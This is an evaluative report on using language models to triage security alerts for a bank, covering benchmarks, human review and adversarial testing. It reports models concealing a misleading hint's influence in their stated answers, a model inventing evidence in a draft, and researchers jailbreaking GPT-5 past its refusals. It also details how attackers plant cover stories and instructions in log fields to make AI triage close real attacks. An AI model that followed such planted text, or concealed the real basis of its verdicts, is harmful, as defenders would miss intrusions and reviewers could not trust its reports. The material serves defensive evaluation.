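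The instructions tell the Strategist that, for scans, the alert's text is often the only signal, and that a lack of related events is not evidence that an alert is harmless. This advice is sensible, but it also suits the test very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from the web scanning described earlier. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same campaign, but AIDA had a similar result on the second campaign with the same instructions, which makes it less likely that the gain is specific to the first.

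A bigger problem is that those 220 alerts were easy to separate from the rest. They all came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed 5 attack alerts instead of 7, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, and the filter would fail at a real bank, where mistyped addresses and search-engine crawlers cause the same errors all day. But because the sample was so easy to separate, the 3.1% miss rate is weak evidence about the harder task of telling a hostile web error from an innocent one.

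AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1, which would be roughly $1,090 a day for the bank. The Strategist alone uses less than a fifth of the tokens, but the other roles could still save more than they cost. If they really prevent four false alarms per 246 harmless alerts, the bank would have about 160 fewer a day, each costing €20 in analyst time under the earlier assumption. The experiment had so few errors that the difference could also be chance.

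The same experiment with other models gives the bank another reason not to choose by F1. Gemma4 31B scored 0.777, compared with 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B, because it escalated 31 of the 246 harmless alerts. But it caught all 54 attack alerts, while Qwen missed four. If missed attacks are as expensive as the bank assumes, Gemma might be the better choice, although 54 alerts are too few to be confident of that.

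### Tests of other security tasks

SIABENCH, a test that Jajodia and colleagues published in March 2026, has two parts. In one, the model receives files from a training exercise, such as a copy of a computer's memory, and uses forensic tools to answer questions about what the attacker did. In the other, it receives an alert with a recording of the network traffic and decides whether the alert is genuine.

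*SecAlertBench* consists of 8,322 alerts from three large enterprises, 30% of them attacks. The model is given only the alert record, which includes the web request and the server's response, and cannot search for more information.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) sets multiple-choice questions about logs of malware in action and about reports on attackers' methods. Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench is closer to ALERT-BENCH. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security vendor SentinelOne, describes how it works. The model answers questions about eight attacks by querying 57 tables of logs that cover 44 days, and it earns partial credit for correct intermediate steps.

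| Test | Date of scores | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABENCH, 25 incidents | March 2026 | 11, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82% of the questions in an average incident and fully solved 8 of 25 |
| SIABENCH, 100 alerts | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Miss rate 0%, false-alarm rate 8% |
| | | GPT-5 | Miss rate 4%, false-alarm rate 0% |
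| | | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Miss rate 6%, false-alarm rate 16% |
| | | GPT-4o-mini | Miss rate 14%, false-alarm rate 36% |
| *SecAlertBench* | 2026 | 16 models | Average miss rate 20.3%, average false-alarm rate 44.1% |
| CyberSOCEval, malware | November 2025 | Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% to 34% correct |
| CyberSOCEval, threat reports | November 2025 | Models that can read images, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% to 53% correct |
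| ExCyTIn-Bench | March 2026 or earlier | Several models | Average score 0.249, best 0.368 |

The two tests of alert triage produced very different results. At the bank, the averages from *SecAlertBench* would mean two missed attacks and about 4,400 false alarms a day, while GPT-5 raised no false alarms on SIABENCH's 100 alerts. SIABENCH took its cases from research datasets and supplied the traffic around each alert, while *SecAlertBench* used alerts from working security teams and supplied less evidence. The *SecAlertBench* figures are also averages over 16 models. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

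*SecAlertBench* may also use the label "attack" differently from the bank's invented test report. One of its sample records is an attempt to exploit Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. *SecAlertBench* labels it "attack" even though the server rejected the request as invalid. The bank's report would have listed it separately as a failed attempt.

A model could answer most questions about a SIABENCH incident correctly and still fail to solve it. Each incident has about nine questions, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic cannot answer questions about what the document does. The newest models did far better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o.

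The models might have learned some solutions to the exercises in training, since these were available online. To check this, Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. GPT-5 stopped some tasks with policy-violation errors. The researchers got around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. A bank can hardly rely on a jailbreak for its defences, so it should count refusals in its own tests.

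CyberSOCEval's low scores partly reflect strict marking. A malware question has up to ten correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and nothing else. Random guessing would score below 1%. Deason and colleagues warn that the scores do not predict how a system would perform in a real security team. They also corrected the malware results after a group at Microsoft found a bug in the test code. SentinelLABS's review still reports malware scores in the teens to high twenties, so anyone comparing models needs to check whether a score is from before or after the correction.

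### Decisions about access

Access decisions are also hard to test because people disagree about the right answer. Groschupp and colleagues asked 307 smartphone users in the US and the UK to write a privacy statement, a short description of what they were willing to share. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about requests from 14 popular apps, such as whether a booking app may see the phone's location. Six models from 2025 or earlier decided on the same requests.

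The models matched the majority of participants in 75% to 86% of tasks, but they matched individual participants less often. GPT-4o made the same choice as the individual participant 66% of the time without the privacy statement and 70% with it. The statement also made GPT-4o more cautious. It allowed something the participant had refused in 10% of its decisions, down from 16% without the statement.

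Participants' choices are also a questionable standard for judging models. In six scenarios written so that the app had no good reason for its request, participants still allowed access 45% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests. Plausible-sounding justifications swayed some other models, including Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which refused only three. When GPT-4o disagreed with a participant and explained its decision, the participant sided with the model 49% of the time. The study does not show whether those explanations were right or merely persuasive.

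The most useful result for an organisation comes from a test in which GPT-4o decided only the requests it was confident about and left the rest to the user. Groschupp and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its decision, and required 100% confidence to allow access and 50% to refuse it. GPT-4o decided 64% of requests and never allowed anything the participant had refused, but in 30% of its decisions it refused something the participant had allowed.

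A company could use a similar rule for employees' access requests, though it would have to expect many complaints. The zero is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same decisions they used to measure the result. The models' training also covered these popular apps, but it would not cover a bank's internal systems. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which GPT-5 did not provide.

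### Do the tests measure what defenders need?

SentinelLABS reviewed four benchmarks, including CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench, and concluded that none measures what matters to defenders. It mainly objected that the benchmarks consist of isolated questions. Analysts work through a queue of alerts, decide which evidence to look at and change their minds as new information arrives. In a multiple-choice test, the test's writer has already chosen the right question and the relevant evidence. None of the four benchmarks measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack.

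SentinelLABS also criticises the use of language models to write questions or grade answers, especially when the same company supplies the grader and the model under test. This applies more to ExCyTIn-Bench than to CyberSOCEval, where Meta's Llama models drafted the questions, which could favour Meta's models, but experts reviewed the questions and ordinary software marks the answers. SentinelOne has a commercial interest here because it competes with Microsoft and with CrowdStrike, which helped build CyberSOCEval. The objection about isolated questions is still good, and anyone can check it against the tests.

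ALERT-BENCH addresses part of SentinelLABS's criticism. It requires the agent to find its own evidence, grades answers against fixed labels instead of using a model as the grader, and reports error bounds. But it still presents each alert in isolation and doesn't measure whether the security team stops attacks sooner. Models may also have seen the test data in training, another of SentinelLABS's concerns, because the logs have been public since 2022. This probably didn't matter much, since five designs built on the same model missed at least 40% of the attacks.

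The test Elastic published in 2026 comes closer to daily work. Its tools have real effects, so a model that decides to open a case or create a chat channel for the response team actually does so. Each task comes in three versions, from a clear request to a vague or slightly misleading one. In one misleading version, an analyst asks whether the "noise" on a server is a false positive, although the intrusion is real. The graders do not know which model they are grading.

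In a separate part of Elastic's evaluation, the model receives about 95 alerts from eight intrusions and must reconstruct exactly eight incidents. This is much closer to working through a queue of alerts. Elastic found that models rank differently from task to task, so a model that is good at finding traces of an intruder may be mediocre at carrying out a response in the right order. A bank should therefore look for results on triage specifically.

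The commercial models named in these results all date from 2025 or earlier. Models from the second half of 2026 would probably score higher, given the progress from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SIABENCH. A newer model might still close alerts after empty searches, because that depends partly on its instructions and the software around it. Deason and colleagues expect organisations to build test sets from their own data, and the bank would need one to find out how a current model handles its alerts.

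## What happens when an attacker writes part of the evidence?

The miss rates reported so far are averages over fixed sets of cases, but an attacker does not pick cases at random. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes the model close an alert it would otherwise escalate. Such wordings hardly change the average, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. The bank's model could have a miss rate of 3.1% in a test and still close nearly every alert about that attacker.

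An attacker can easily write part of a security log, because logs record what outsiders send. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists fields that an outsider can fill, including the web address in a request, the browser name sent with it and the username in a login attempt. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the internal network. The request that carries out the attack can also contain a message to the model, which the bank's software will log.

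### Instructions and cover stories

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model, with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text as data, so the database never runs it. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives the bank's instructions and the log entries as one text and predicts what comes next. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

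A cover story is a false but plausible explanation, such as a file name that suggests approved maintenance, or an invented ticket number in the field where an employee has to justify emergency access. It contains no instruction, so a model can treat every field strictly as data and still reach the wrong verdict because the data are false. Filters don't solve this either, since honest administrators write the same kind of text.

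Pandey and Bhujang tested several kinds of message on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, using 120 malicious log entries for each combination of message, task and defence. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack benign. False claims that someone in authority had approved the activity, which both ask for a verdict and give a reason for it, worked 68% of the time. When the researchers marked the fields as untrusted data, the rate fell to 15%. It was higher, at 22% and 33%, when they added a keyword filter or restricted the model's possible answers, so extra defences did not reliably help.

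Summaries were easier to manipulate than verdicts. Without defences, text that imitated the end of the log and then added a forged conclusion succeeded in 96% of cases. The resulting summaries usually omitted the attack, understated it or described it as needing no action. They rarely labelled it benign outright, so a monitor that checks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all of these failures.

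Attack success rates vary widely between studies and models. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu et al., 2026) reports an average of 83% across three commercial models. Layered defences cut the success rate by about 90%, to 8.4%. Attacks that split a message across several log entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, worked 76% of the time. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs and can run repair commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86% of trials.

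Defences can also make a model leave out evidence. The University of Illinois paper *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) describes translation, editing, extraction and counting tests in which a model could follow a planted instruction, process it as ordinary content or ignore it. With one defence, Llama 3.3 70B did not follow 99% of planted instructions, up from 48% without it. But it kept the content that the task needed in 71% of cases, down from 97%. Leaving out such content could be worse in triage, because text that tries to manipulate the model is itself strong evidence of an attack.

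### Triage at a simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how many attacks a language model removes from the analysts' queue. The study simulated a large company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated company had 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources that produced about 415,000 events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, such as stolen login sessions and employees copying data, as well as harmless activity that looks similar, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

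The model sees very little of this directly. Detection rules turn suspicious events into signals, and ordinary software combines the signals about one person, device or service into a risk score r between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w changes the score to:

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each therefore give a score of 0.75, which is enough for an alert if the signals come from different rules. The model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as the employee's role and working hours. In the basic setup, software closes the alert if the model labels it "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

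In one simulated two-day period, the alerts covered 39 of 73 attacks. Canale counted an attack as lost only if the model closed every alert about it.

| Setup | False alarms per day | Attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-Lite with stricter limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, searching for its own evidence | 9.3 | 9 |

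In the basic setup, the two models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, the bank would miss three or four of its ten real attacks every day. The models wrongly closed an even larger share of individual alerts, closing 21 to 31 of the 59 that showed part of an attack, but some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

Prompt injection explains few of these losses. Some fields in this run contained planted instructions, so Canale compared the same cases with and without them. Even when every field the attacker could write contained instructions, they led Flash-Lite to close only one attack and to keep three it would otherwise have closed. They led Gemini 4 to close none.

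### When the attacker can try again

Cover stories were more effective. Canale had Flash-Lite play the attacker and write text for the fields a real attacker would control. After each attempt, Flash-Lite received only the verdict, then tried again. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
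| Also closed after one attempt | 6 | 4 |
| Also closed within four attempts | 10 | 4 |
| Also closed within eight attempts | 15 | not tested |

With eight attempts, the attacker raised the share of attacks that Flash-Lite closed from 41% to 74%. The stricter limits on closing reduced the attacker's additional successes from 15 to 8. The attacker had less success against Gemini 4 but still doubled the number of attacks that model closed.

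An evaluator has to measure the effect of retries by running them, because it cannot be calculated from the first attempt's success rate. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For Flash-Lite, with q at 22%, this formula predicts 86% after eight attempts, but the measured figure was 56%. For Gemini 4, it predicts about 53% after four attempts, but the measured figure stayed at 17%. Some cases are evidently much harder to disguise than others.

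Failed attempts can help the defender. More than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the activity malicious, so experimenting on a bank's live system would draw attention. For this reason, David C recommends logging enough to notice failed attempts. However, an attacker who can buy the same product could rehearse on a private copy.

A stricter standard of proof for closing alerts, like AIDA's, helps only if text the attacker wrote doesn't count as proof. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields behind any "benign" verdict. Ordinary software could then look up a claimed ticket number in the bank's own records, or refuse to close an alert if outsiders can write to every cited field.

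### A fixed policy for what the model may close

The engineer Kellogg, in *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations*, argues that security checks by a language model have no value, because a competent attacker can always get past them. He recommends fixed controls such as restricted permissions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) partly supports this view. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence setups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

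That filter had an easier job than triage, because code can check whether a reply contains a known secret. It cannot check whether a closed alert was really harmless, or the bank would not need the model. But code can decide which alerts the model is allowed to close, and Canale tested a system that does this:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to the analysts.
2. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more also go to the analysts, without a call to the model.
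3. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. Software closes one only if the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

The score depends on which detection rules fired and how often they normally fire, so a persuasive explanation in a log field does not lower it. Canale also improved the detection software so that it ignored more activity known to be harmless and passed part of each signal's weight to linked people, devices and services. One attack therefore usually raised several alerts.

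Canale ran this system in three simulated worlds, each covering a separate two-day period with its own random events, and then in three new worlds generated after the design was final.

| | First three worlds | Three fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Attacks with at least one alert | 127 | 128 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model answered | 102 | 105 |
| Left to the model | 25 | 23 |
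| Lost because of the model | 0 | 4 |
| Share of all attacks that reached analysts | 61% | 57% |
| False alarms per day, without and with the model | 17.8 and 5.8 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

The model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack in the first three worlds, but the result there is still zero because each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The calculations for the bank assume one alert per attack, so every wrongly closed alert counts as a missed attack. The policy also gives the least protection against quiet attackers. If they trigger few rules, their risk score stays below 0.9 and the model makes the decision.

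The four losses in the fresh worlds show that a clean result on 25 attacks proves little. Over all six worlds, the model lost 4 of the 48 attacks left to it, or 8% (95% interval roughly 3% to 20%). A model with a true loss rate of 8% would have no losses in 25 unrelated attacks about one time in nine.

Better detection mattered more than the policy. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with a simpler detection system and 67% with the improved one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The policy's limits on closing kept four attacks from being closed across the first three worlds and added 2.5 false alarms a day.

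Detection was also the main weakness. Canale had tuned the rules on 16 of the 26 attack types and written the other ten afterwards. In the first three worlds, the system found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) from the 16 types, but only 14 of 81 (17%) from the other ten. Most of the unfamiliar attacks never produced an alert, so the model did not cause this gap. For a bank facing a new technique, the model's miss rate could matter much less than the attacks that never reach it.

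Canale's test of cover stories against the whole system was small, because only eight of the 25 attacks left to the model had a field that the attacker could write. One of the eight needed no cover story, because Gemini 4 closed it when asked a second time. The attacker failed to hide any of the other seven. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert under attack, but each attack had another alert that remained open. Seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

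How a provider trains a model can make these problems worse. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers with points. On attack types left out of the training, the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% across six runs.

The scoring may explain this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was harmless and lost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it for review earned half a point for an attack and nothing for a harmless alert. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p points on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. Under the costs assumed earlier, the bank would want alerts reviewed once p reaches 0.01%. Raising the penalty for closing an attack had mixed results, so the explanation remains unproven. The trained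 model also gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the policy's confidence limit never stopped it from closing an alert.

### What a simulation can establish

In a simulation, the researcher knows about every attack, including the 82 that produced no alert in the first three worlds. A bank never has such a complete list for its own logs. The researcher can also change one thing, such as the text in a log field, and replay otherwise identical events. This makes the simulation good evidence that cover stories changed the verdicts and that the limits on closing alerts kept attacks from being dismissed.

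The bank cannot use it to predict its own rates. The two-day worlds had about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, far more than a real company would face. Every system kept complete logs, and reliable tables linked people to their devices. These conditions make detection easier, so the 61% is closer to a best case than a forecast. Canale's detection systems did far worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a staged intrusion. Within a limit of 100 false alarms a day, they found the intruders' activity only once, though these records came from a single source and lacked the linking tables.

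Canale put real models into the simulated company. Simulating the model as well is much less reliable. Pandey and Bhujang built a stand-in for GPT-4o-mini from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time, but none succeeded with the real model.

### Specifying an adversarial test

An adversarial test measures how a system performs against someone who is trying to make it fail. Its result means little without a description of that person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft published on 9 November, provides terms for that description. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft covers what NIST now calls SI ("super intelligence") and called AI in earlier editions. According to NIST (2026), it focuses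 on agents, which would include a triage model that runs its own searches. The terms may still change, because the draft is open for comment until 18 December.

According to an OECD summary, the 2025 edition sorts attackers' goals by the property they want to violate. Getting the model to close an alert about a real attack violates integrity, flooding analysts with false alarms violates availability, and making the model reveal confidential log entries violates privacy. The edition lists prompt injection under generative AI. It lists evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it, under predictive AI. A cover story is closer to evasion even when a generative model reads it, so a bank that tests only for prompt injection could overlook it.

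The entries below are invented, like those in the bank's earlier test report.

| What the test must specify | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the alerts about a successful intrusion closed without review. A separate test covers floods of false alarms. |
| Capabilities | The attacker can write emails, file names, web addresses and usernames, but cannot change the bank's own records. |
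| Knowledge | The attacker has the same product and knows the policy, but not the exact instructions to the model. |
| Attempts and feedback | 50 attempts per attack, with the verdict visible after each. |
| Failure | The system closes every alert about an attack after any attempt. The report also counts single alerts closed and summaries that leave out the attack. |

To assess capabilities, the evaluator has to trace which fields reach the model, because logging software may shorten or drop some of them. Seymour did this for a real company's systems in *Poisoning the SOC*. An evaluator who inserts text directly into the model's input skips this step and may test attacks that could never happen.

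An audit should assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice in security research and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. It distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model itself, those who see the probabilities behind its answers, and those who see only the answers. Canale's attacker saw only the answers and still succeeded.

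The test also needs an attacker that adapts, because a fixed list of old attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. As with repeated runs, retries do not enlarge the sample.

Newer models resist the old lists of attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks collected in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks, share notes and build on each other's best attempts. Resistance fell as the attacking models became more capable, and strong enough attackers succeeded even against models that had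 seemed robust, although the Gemini models ran without their usual protections. A bank that passes an adversarial test this year would therefore have to repeat it with next year's attackers.

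## Does human review make the recommendation safe?

A bank that cannot rule out such attacks may rely on its analysts to catch the model's mistakes. Keeping a person in charge is the usual safeguard, and some laws require it. Human review helps only if the reviewer sees the case, has time to examine it, has evidence other than the model's own account, can tell good reasons from bad ones, and can overrule the model without being penalized.

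### The alerts nobody sees

Under the bank's plan, the model closes about 9,873 alerts a day and escalates 127. Every attack it misses is among the 9,873, which no analyst reviews. Careful review of the 127 can remove false alarms but can't recover the missed attacks, and an analyst will sometimes dismiss a real attack that the model caught.

Reviewing the 127 escalations at ten minutes each takes about 21 hours, or the full shifts of three analysts. The bank can probably staff that. But if its model had the 27% false-alarm rate of the Amazon agent described earlier, the same review would take about 445 hours a day, and three analysts would have roughly half a minute per alert.

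### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

If the bank does ask its analysts to confirm every closure, the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

The best evidence on security analysts comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group worked without AI. The second saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's triage agent, and knew that about 5% of its "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. The third received the emails in the agent's order of priority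 but did not know that an AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For example, Bono gave a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 a "not malicious" verdict and the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's queue contained one attack with a false all-clear and one harmless email with a false warning.

| Email and agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts who saw the verdict (56) | Analysts without AI (52) |
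|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, "malicious" | Analyst catches it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, "not malicious" | Analyst agrees it is harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, "malicious" | Analyst wrongly calls it an attack | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, "not malicious" | Analyst misses it | 46% | 17% |

A false all-clear from the agent nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed. But trusting the agent's all-clears also helped analysts recognise more of the harmless emails. The differences in the rows for "malicious" verdicts are small and could be chance, so analysts did not simply accept those verdicts.

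With the agent's verdicts, the analysts averaged 50.5 seconds per email, compared with 56.9 without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The large gain appears only if analysts skip the emails that the agent labels harmless. Bono calculates that they would then find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many if the agent were less accurate and the queue contained more attacks. Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it labels harmless, as Microsoft's product already does, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway.

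That conclusion depends on what a missed attack costs. Analysts who saw a false all-clear still caught 54% of the attacks, while automatic closure catches none. At the experiment's pace, confirming every closure would take the bank about 138 analyst hours a day and catch as many as 60 of the 110 attacks that the model misses each year. If ten minutes of analyst time cost €20, each attack caught would cost about €100,000, half of the €200,000 assumed earlier for a missed attack.

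The bank would probably catch far fewer than 60, though, because only about one in 32,000 of its all-clears would be wrong, compared with one in 20 in the experiment. Few people could keep checking carefully through so many correct verdicts.

Analysts' misses also add to the model's. If they dismissed 12% of the attacks that the model escalated, as analysts did in the trial, the bank would miss another 1.2 attacks a day, four times as many as the model misses. Analysts should make better decisions with ten minutes per alert than with 50 seconds per email, but the bank would have to measure this.

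The errors in Bono's study were artificial, Microsoft was testing its own product, and each analyst judged only one false all-clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that did find the bias in such experts found much weaker effects. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome. Bono's participants were professionals doing a realistic task, but their employers' security did not depend on their answers, and they were paid for speed as well as accuracy.

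The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst, ran a study of more than 140 participants. They reported that analysts with AI help were faster and 22–29% more accurate. This is compatible with Bono's result, because average accuracy can rise while analysts get worse on the cases where the AI is wrong.

Learning when to distrust a model also requires finding out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions and then discuss five of them with a model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the truthful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the false one 21%. Without this feedback, the truthful model persuaded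 them 38% of the time and the false one 48%. The participants were not security analysts, but analysts would get less feedback on closed alerts than the participants who were told the answers, since a missed attack may not come to light for months, if ever.

### An assistant in a working security team

In a field study, Banstola and colleagues examined how analysts treat a model's verdicts in daily work. They compared the model's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from the spring and summer of 2026, which six experienced analysts had closed. The analysts reused text from most of the drafts, but kept the verdict on only 67% of tickets and the recommended action on 69%.

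Their corrections went almost entirely in one direction, however. The counts below follow from the published figures.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept it | Analyst judged the alert less serious | Analyst judged it more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |

Analysts often had good reasons to downgrade an alert. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 came from a rule about a tunnelling service, and the analysts knew that students often used such tunnels. But they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. All 38 could plausibly have been right when most alerts are harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study cannot show how often analysts would catch the mistake the bank fears most.

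The study does show the value of evidence that the model did not write. In the first four weeks, the assistant reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only 1.4% of tickets. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had ordinary software take screenshots of the original pages, and use rose to 47.9% of tickets in the last four weeks, though other changes may have contributed. The model could not fabricate a screenshot, but in one draft it still invented a suspicious web address. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from.

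Screenshots show what a search returned, but not whether the model ran the right search. A reviewer who sees an authentic but empty result could make the same mistake as the agents that closed alerts after empty searches.

The three most active analysts took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket with the assistant. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved 30% to 50% of the time, but they rely on the analysts' own guesses of how long the work would take by hand. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes an earlier trial in which the researchers who had built the assistant timed themselves on eight tickets, working each one both with and without it. The assistant cut the total time by 36%. The saving was 56% when they had already worked the ticket by hand, but only 4% when they used the assistant first. Already knowing the ticket seems to have saved about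 as much time as using the assistant.

### What an explanation leaves out

A reviewer who has no time to repeat the investigation has to judge the model's stated reasons, which may leave out what determined the verdict. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. It gave them exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

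Young counted mentions with a rough keyword search. Across models, the share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%. Showing reviewers the full reasoning would help but would not solve the problem. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), Young used other models to judge the reasoning and found that the 12 models tested acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. At the bank, a planted ticket number could lead the model to close an alert while its explanation cited only the employee's normal working hours.

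Explanations can make reviewers less careful. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong. Other practitioners thought only experts can reliably spot such errors, but many expect junior analysts to benefit most from the help.

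Asking the model to explain itself again is not an independent check either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked with a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted its answers. The analyst who found the invented web address asked where it came from, which was a better question because the answer can be checked against the logs.

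### The price of disagreeing

Even an analyst who suspects a mistake may have little reason to pursue it. At the bank, an analyst who reopened closed alerts at random would work more slowly than colleagues and would almost always find that the alerts had been closed correctly. A manager who looks only at speed would consider this poor work. Some practitioners in the study by Thurner and colleagues also believed that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

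Analysts in the university's security operations centre used the assistant unofficially and at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues expect that this made them cautious, and leave open what would happen if management approved the tool. The bank's analysts would have that approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who reviews an AI's output should not benefit if it is approved. It also proposes rotating people between assisted and unassisted work and having them practise regularly without AI to keep their skills. The bank could go further and count time spent on a justified check as completed work, even when the model was right.

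### Four ways to organise the review

The bank could have analysts approve each closure, approve types of alert in advance, check a sample, or decide before they see the verdict. The workloads below are calculated using 50 seconds for a quick confirmation and ten minutes for a full investigation.

| Design | Daily work | Missed attacks it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each closure | 138 hours | About half at best |
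| Approve types of alert in advance | Almost none | None among the types approved for closure |
| Investigate 100 random closures | 17 hours | One in about 320 days |
| Investigate every alert before seeing the verdict | 1,667 hours | Most, but the model saves no work |

In the most familiar design, a person approves each action, and people tire of this quickly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve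 more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

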